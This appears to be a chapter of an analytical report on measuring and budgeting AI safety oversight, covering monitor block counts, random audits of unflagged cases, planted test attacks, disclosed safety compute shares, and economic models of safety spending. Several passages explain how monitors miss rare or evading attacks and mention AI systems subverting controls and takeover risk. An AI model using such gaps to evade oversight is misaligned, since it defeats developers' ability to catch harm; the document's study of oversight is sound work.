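A record of no blocks can mean that nobody attempted anything harmful or that the monitor never ran. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which a classifier meant to intercept biological risks did not run on a system that collected feedback from contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The system involved about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. A setting intended for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the logs that would have revealed the problem.

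Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations it had kept. People read 62 that the scan had marked as high-risk and that were not part of red-teaming, and they found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. Their review doesn't show what the scan missed. If the scan overlooked one harmful conversation in every million, it would have missed about 133.

The number of blocks can be a misleading measure of harmful attempts, even when the monitor works. In the earlier example, a monitor that blocked everything it flagged would record 10,089 blocks per million cases. If harmful attempts fell by half, it would record only about 45 fewer blocks, a change of less than half a percent. An increase in harmless traffic could easily hide that drop.

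Counting only the blocks that reviewers confirm as harmful removes the false alarms, but a drop in the count is still ambiguous. A monitor that blocks 90 of 100 harmful attempts would block only 45 if the number of attempts halved, or if attackers learned to evade it and its catch rate fell from 90% to 45%. The number of harmful actions that get through would fall from 10 to 5 in the first case and rise from 10 to 55 in the second.

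A confirmed block doesn't always mean that the monitor prevented harm. The action might have failed anyway, or the attacker might have rephrased the request and succeeded soon after. If one person gives up after five blocked attempts, the monitor has prevented at most one crime, but the total number of confirmed blocks rises by five.

### Checking cases that nobody flagged

Developers can estimate how much harm a monitor misses by having people check a random sample of the cases it did not flag. In the running example, 10 of about 990,000 unflagged cases are harmful. If people check 10,000 of these cases at random, they have a 90% chance of finding nothing. If they do find nothing, the rule of three implies that the monitor could still have missed up to 297 harmful cases, so the developer could be confident only that it catches at least 23% of harm. At five minutes each, the checks would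 take about as long as reviewing every case the monitor flagged.

The same checks are much better at detecting a serious breakdown. If the monitor missed 500 harmful cases instead of 10, reviewers would expect to find about five of them. A modest random sample can therefore show that a monitor has stopped working for a common type of harm, though it can't measure how well a good monitor catches a rare one.

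Reviewers are more likely to find missed harmful cases if they check more of the cases that scored just below the alarm threshold. Suppose 7 of the 10 missed cases are among the 1% of unflagged cases with the highest scores. The developer could check one in ten of that group and one in a thousand of the rest, about 2,000 checks in all. Reviewers would then have a 52% chance of finding at least one harmful case, compared with about 2% if the 2,000 checks were spread evenly.

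To get an unbiased estimate from the findings, the developer counts each harmful case from the first group as 10 and each one from the second as 1,000. Reviewers are still likely to miss harm that the monitor scores as perfectly safe. In this example there are three such cases, and reviewers would have only a 0.3% chance of finding any of them. A capable attacker may produce these very cases.

Planting known harmful cases is far cheaper. If a developer inserts 100 simulated attacks and the monitor catches 90, its true catch rate for attacks like these is probably between 82% and 95%. This method needs 100 cases instead of hundreds of thousands, but the result applies only to attacks the developer thought of. OpenAI's combination of simulated attacks and audits of real traffic makes sense because the simulated attacks give a fairly precise catch rate for known dangers, while the audits have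 some chance of revealing an unknown one.

### Measuring what an inspection prevents

Random checks show how much harm remains, but a developer dividing a budget also needs to know how much another check would prevent. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) measured a very similar effect for workplace safety inspections. They studied a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration programme that inspected workplaces with high injury rates and assigned some of the inspections at random. Because of this random assignment, later differences in injuries could be attributed to the inspections.

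Each inspection prevented an average of about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years across the workplaces in the lottery, a reduction of 9%. That average is also the expected benefit of inspecting one more workplace drawn from the same group, which is the figure to use when setting a budget.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel then used machine learning to estimate what the agency could have achieved with the same number of inspections. Sending inspectors where they would avert the most injuries would have prevented roughly twice as many as its actual inspections did. Sending them where injuries were likely to be most common would have done nearly as well. The gap between these two approaches may be larger for AI, because in some of the riskiest cases a reviewer can't tell what is wrong or can't do anything about it.

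A developer could run a similar lottery among projects that fall just below its threshold for human review, giving extra review to a random half and comparing later incidents in the two halves. None of these projects would otherwise have received the extra review, so nobody would lose protection, and the experiment would be easier to defend than one that withholds an existing safeguard.

The numbers would be harder to interpret. Suppose each half has 1,000 projects, and 40 incidents follow in the half without extra review and 30 in the half with it. The difference of 10 is only slightly larger than the variation expected by chance, so the developer couldn't be sure that review had helped. The workplaces averaged about 27 serious injuries each over five years. If injuries had been a thousand times rarer, an equally precise comparison would have needed roughly a thousand times as many workplaces.

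The developer also needs to count incidents in a way that doesn't depend on the review. Workplace injuries become known whether or not an inspector visits, but much AI misbehaviour is found only when someone looks for it. The reviewed half could therefore appear more dangerous just because reviewers found more incidents there. Customer reports, or a later audit of equal depth in both halves, would give a fairer comparison.

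Five years of results would also cover many generations of models, so an estimate from one model may be out of date by the time the developer has it, particularly if the next model fails in different ways. Attackers can respond to the lottery by moving from a reviewed account to an unreviewed one. The experiment would then overstate how much harm review prevents, because some of the harm would only have moved to unreviewed accounts.

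## What developers disclose about their safety spending

Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. It published the estimate in September, alongside measurements of agent oversight and AI's share of its research. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the company will publish such measures regularly. Outsiders can use them to track changes in its spending, but safety research overlaps only partly with an oversight budget.

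### What Anthropic's 6% includes

The 6% is a share of R&D computing power, which excludes the processors that serve customers. Anthropic also defined safety research narrowly. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, says the company excluded work that improves both safety and capability, and the computing power that runs its safety classifiers. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, would probably not count as safety research, because it also makes the model more useful.

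The figure doesn't include people's time. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and pass about 50 to human reviewers, whose work uses almost no computing power. The company also warned that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so the percentage doesn't measure its whole safety effort.

A single week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose R&D uses 100 units of computing power and safety research gets 6 of them. If the company then starts a training run that takes another 50 units, the safety share falls to 4%, although nobody has cut any safety work.

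News reports disagree about what a second number in the disclosure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the R&D that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all R&D computing power used for AI-driven work. If EconoTimes is right, the 12% doesn't measure safety work and shouldn't be used as a higher estimate of safety spending.

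Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much it spends on safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) estimates that paying customers accounted for no more than 27% to 38% of the company's compute spending. If customers took that much and R&D took the rest, safety research used about 4% of the total. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If 4% of that went to safety research, it came to about $30 million a week.

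### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. Aligning a model means making it pursue the goals its developers intend.

The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so the promised amount would not grow with the company. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to You's analysis. If its computing power had grown at that rate from 2023, the promised amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three. Anyone who read the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's future computing power would have expected far more than the company had promised.

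OpenAI seems to have fallen short even of the narrower promise. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team responsible, that the company had never met the commitment and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. OpenAI had disbanded the team earlier that month.

The 20% and the 6% are hard to compare. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it held at one date to one research problem, while Anthropic estimated that 6% of one week's R&D went to safety research in general. A percentage from Google DeepMind or Meta would be equally hard to compare unless the company also explained what the figure covered and what total it was a share of. Overall figures like these also don't show how much a company spends on human review, red-teaming or evaluation.

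### Proposals for standard accounts

Two people at the same company could honestly report very different safety shares. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an invented company that uses 66% of its computing power for research that improves capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also feeds into training. Another 4% goes to other R&D, 4% to classifiers that detect misuse and 19% to the remaining customer use, and 7% is idle. The table shows four safety shares the company could report if it doesn't count the 2% that serves customers as R&D.

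| What counts as safety | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R&D that doesn't improve capabilities | All computing power | 4% |
| R&D that doesn't improve capabilities | All R&D | 5.9% |
| The same R&D plus classifiers | All computing power | 8% |
| The same R&D plus classifiers | All R&D plus classifiers | 11.1% |

Dean and Larsen propose a common method that would remove this freedom:

1. The company logs every job on its processors, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long.
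2. It converts different chips to a common unit, sorts the jobs by purpose using AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample would catch large-scale mislabelling but could easily miss a small amount. Projects that use more computing power are more likely to be chosen. If a company had mislabelled 10% of the computing power in this category, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of 30 descriptions came from a mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be 45%. In either case, someone would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the description.

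The scheme is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it counts any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) defends this broad definition, arguing that counting harmless work as capabilities research is much more acceptable than missing real capabilities research. It also treats activities that need little computing power as negligible, which makes sense for a slowdown but would leave out most human review.

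The scheme may be too imprecise to measure safety spending. Dean and Larsen think companies could exploit the basic version, but stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, an auditor could easily confirm a cut in capabilities research from 66% to 20%, their example of a slowdown. But the error would be larger than the 4% that the invented company uses for other R&D.

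In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of measures to track whether a company's oversight keeps pace as AI takes over more of its research. They define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Their measures include how computing power is distributed, how many researchers a company employs, how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls.

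The easiest measures to collect describe what a company spends. Chan and colleagues consider the distribution of computing power and researcher headcount relatively straightforward to report. They expect retrospective studies of how well oversight worked to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. But a developer dividing its budget would learn much more from such a study. For example, if the study found that reviewers had caught 60 serious errors and missed 40, and showed why, the developer could estimate what another reviewer or a better monitor would catch, which it could not do from the number of processors assigned to safety.

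Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. That would keep each company's figures private, but an industry total could hide a company that spends almost nothing.

### Replacing tests that no longer help

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports show that a developer can have to change the kind of evidence it relies on when its tests become *saturated*, meaning that models do so well on them that they no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. By February, most of Anthropic's tests of whether its models could work autonomously were saturated, and Anthropic based its judgement about automated R&D mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

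Running a saturated test again has almost no value because the result is predictable. A survey costs little and can draw on experience that no test captures, but 16 respondents is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and had all given the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. They also worked for the company whose model they were judging and could easily have shared the same blind spots.

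Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D by Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument with access to some non-public material. METR (2026) released an original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim. The risk could still have been very low, but the report did not give outside readers enough reason to believe that it was.

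Anthropic published its second risk report in August. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", though less confidently than before, and that the company's best task-based tests were saturated. The commentary treats this rating as unchanged, although METR had described the February conclusion as "very low".

The August report also drew on Anthropic's experience of using its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products' codebases. AI assistance had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not believe it had doubled the pace. This evidence bears more directly than a test score on the worry that AI will speed up research beyond anyone's control. But nobody observed how fast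 the same research would have gone without AI, so the estimate still depends on judgement.

An experiment could reduce that dependence. Chan and colleagues list randomised trials comparing people and AI on research tasks, which they warn take much more effort than surveys. A trial would be worth the expense if a result above some level would make Anthropic strengthen its safeguards or delay a model. Outside review is another option. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

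### How large the total should be

Spending figures can't show whether a developer spends enough. To judge that, the developer has to compare the harm another unit of spending would avert with what the unit costs. In the earlier example with three separate harms, the next unit averts about 0.5 points once the developer has spent 60 units. If a unit costs the equivalent of 0.5 points, 60 units is the right total. The developer then spends 30 points, which is 33% of the 90-point expected loss it is protecting against.

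Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) that, for two broad families of return curves, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without protection.

The limit is easy to derive for the exponential returns used earlier, where spending z dollars reduces an expected loss of L dollars to L exp(−kz). The company wants to minimise the remaining loss plus the spending:

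L exp(−kz) + z

At the minimum, the last dollar averts exactly one dollar of loss, so kL exp(−kz) = 1. Solving for z gives

z = ln(kL)/k

Now write u for kL, which is the loss that the first dollar averts. Dividing the best spending by the expected loss gives

z/L = ln(u)/u

The slope of this curve is (1 − ln u)/u². It is zero when u = e, about 2.72, where the ratio reaches its maximum of 1/e, or 36.8%. If u is 1 or less, even the first dollar spent averts no more than a dollar of harm, so the company should spend nothing.

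| Loss averted by the first dollar (u) | Best spending, as a share of expected loss | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| $1.05 | 4.6% | 95% |
| $2.00 | 34.7% | 50% |
| $2.72 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| $10.00 | 23.0% | 10% |
| $100.00 | 4.6% | 1% |

A low percentage can therefore be right for opposite reasons. A company that spends 4.6% may have safeguards so effective that it needs few of them, or so poor that adding more would be a waste. Outsiders can't tell which from the percentage alone.

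The Gordon–Loeb limit of 37% is a share of expected loss, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of R&D computing power. It is also unrelated to a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which Gan cites, that at least a third of AI R&D spending should go to safety and ethical use. If a developer's expected harm were $100 billion and its R&D budget $20 billion, a third of the budget would be $6.7 billion, while the Gordon–Loeb limit would be $37 billion.

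### Exceptions to the 37% limit

The limit depends on the shape of the return curve. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that spending up to half the expected loss can be justified under Gordon and Loeb's general conditions, and close to all of it under slightly weaker ones. The same year, Kjell Hausken found exceptions among S-shaped curves, where early spending achieves little.

The simplest exception is a safety measure that works only when complete. In the earlier threshold example, a complete set of tests took 20 units and removed a 20-point harm. If each unit costs 0.9 points, the developer should spend 18 points, or 90% of the expected loss, on the tests.

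The calculation also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a smaller loss that is sure to happen, as long as the average loss is the same. A company that insures thousands of laptops can reasonably do this. But people facing a permanent catastrophe may want to pay more to prevent it than the average loss implies, because they could not recover from it.

A more practical problem is that a developer usually bears only part of the harm it causes. Suppose the expected loss to society is $10 billion, and the first dollar of safety spending averts $10 of it. The best amount for society to have spent on safety is $2.3 billion, or 23% of the original loss, which leaves an expected loss of $1 billion.

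If the developer bears a fifth of the loss, its own expected loss is $2 billion, and its first dollar of safety spending saves it only $2. It will spend about $0.7 billion, or 34.7% of its own expected loss, leaving $5 billion of total expected harm. That percentage is close to the theoretical maximum, but the amount is less than a third of what would be best for society. If the developer bears a tenth of the loss or less, it will spend nothing.

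A developer could therefore follow the Gordon–Loeb rule exactly and still spend far too little.

### Where extra computing power would come from

A developer that decides to do more safety research has to take the computing power from something else. Gan models a company that divides its processors among capability research, safety research and customers during an 18-month period of rapid AI progress. At the start, capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%. In the model, a regulator tries to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, while limiting both the services that customers give up and the delay to each new capability.

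Safety research builds up knowledge, S, and the danger at any moment is multiplied by e^(−S). Adding 0.69 to S therefore halves all later danger. With a share s of computing power, knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/5%)]

At the starting safety share of 5%, half of the company's learning comes from studying models it has already released, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half comes from dedicated computing power, which has diminishing returns. Nearly tripling the share to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. But after 18 months at the higher share, the danger is 12% of what it would be with no safety knowledge, compared with 21% at the original share.

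In Gan's baseline, a plan that shifts computing power from customers to safety work, especially early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Early work is more valuable because the knowledge it produces protects against all later danger. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth.

The fall to 51% depends on risk judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including the 75% starting probability and the judgement that a safety regime could reduce it to 40%. Gan reads that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and chose the 0.086 to match it, so Gan assumes, rather than tests, that safety research works well. If the starting probability is 25%, the same kind of plan reduces it to 14%. In both cases the plan removes about half of the cumulative danger.

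The baseline also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, that safety knowledge never becomes outdated, and that a regulator can see and enforce how the company uses its processors. If stronger models made old safety methods useless, early research would protect against less of the later danger.

Gan mainly asks whether the processors for safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged, while taking them from capability research slows it. A slower schedule gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrives, but it also lengthens the company's exposure to the models it already has. If the company starts from the customer-funded plan with constant shares, a unit of safety computing power reduces danger by 25% more when it comes from capability research than when it comes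 from customers.

That advantage may not justify slower research, which also delays when the company finishes and can use its research processors to serve customers. Gan compares the danger averted per unit of customer services lost.

| After development finishes | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed processors | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of them | 0.084 | 0.111 |

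In the first case, customers should give up the processors, and in the second, capability research should contribute too. The answer changes when customers end up with 63.5% of the computing power.

It also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the computing power, because a cut then causes less delay. Gan argues that Anthropic is past this point, since at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. But Gan's own upper estimate for customers is 38%, which could leave as little as 62% for everything else, and some of that is not capability research. The accounts therefore don't show whether Anthropic is above 64%.

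Gan set the 11.5% limit on lost services as a policy choice, and the model finds the best use of that loss, so it doesn't determine how much safety research is enough. The model also treats safety research as a single activity, so a developer can't use it to choose between another red-teamer and another reviewer.

### Better techniques or a larger budget

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, describes two ways to make a developer's AI safer. Researchers can invent techniques that give more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or someone can persuade the developer to give up more usefulness. Redwood calls the second a larger *safety budget*, which includes delays and withheld releases as well as money.

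With exponential returns, doubling a technique's effectiveness reduces risk as much as doubling the spending on it. But a developer may spend less when a technique improves. Suppose the expected loss is 100 points and each point of spending removes about 5% of the remaining risk. Under the Gordon–Loeb rule, the developer spends 32 points and leaves 20 points of risk. If a better technique removes about 10% per point, the developer spends 23 points. It saves 9 points but leaves 10 points of risk, compared with 4 if it had kept spending 32.

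Redwood's model works best for a developer that cares about the same risks as the safety researchers but is in a hurry, perhaps because a more reckless rival is a year behind. Such a developer will choose the measures that avert the most risk for the resources they require. The model also works when employees bargain with a company that is less concerned about those risks and can choose which concessions to ask for.

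Oddly, making a careful developer more capable can increase its safety spending. If extra progress becomes less valuable to the developer as it pulls ahead, it can give up more of it for safety. Redwood expects this effect to be weaker in practice, because discoveries spread to rivals through products, hiring, conversation and hacking.

Redwood's main objection to its own model is that many developers will adopt safety measures to satisfy someone else. Suppose that, for the same cost, a better internal monitor would avert 10 points of harm and a polished safety report would avert 1. A developer seeking to reduce risk would buy the monitor, but one that wants to calm critics who can't inspect its monitors may buy the report. Increasing that developer's safety budget may only produce more reports.

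A legal limit on the probability of an AI takeover could in principle restore the efficient choice, because the developer would look for the cheapest way to meet it. Redwood doubts this will happen. It expects companies to impose takeover risks of around 10% or 20% a year, which governments would find intolerable if they believed the estimates. So if a company did show that it met a legal limit, Redwood would worry more that the risk assessment was wrong than that the limit was too loose.

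Redwood concludes that people outside a company should also consider which requests are politically feasible and easy to verify. It favours techniques that work even if the company using them isn't sincerely committed to them. It also worries that, by thinking like a hurried developer, it has focused too much on cheap measures and too little on large changes in how companies behave.

Publishing spending shares could itself create this kind of pressure. If investors or regulators reward a higher safety percentage, a developer can raise it by running larger safety experiments on more processors, but not by hiring ten more reviewers, even if the reviewers would prevent more harm.
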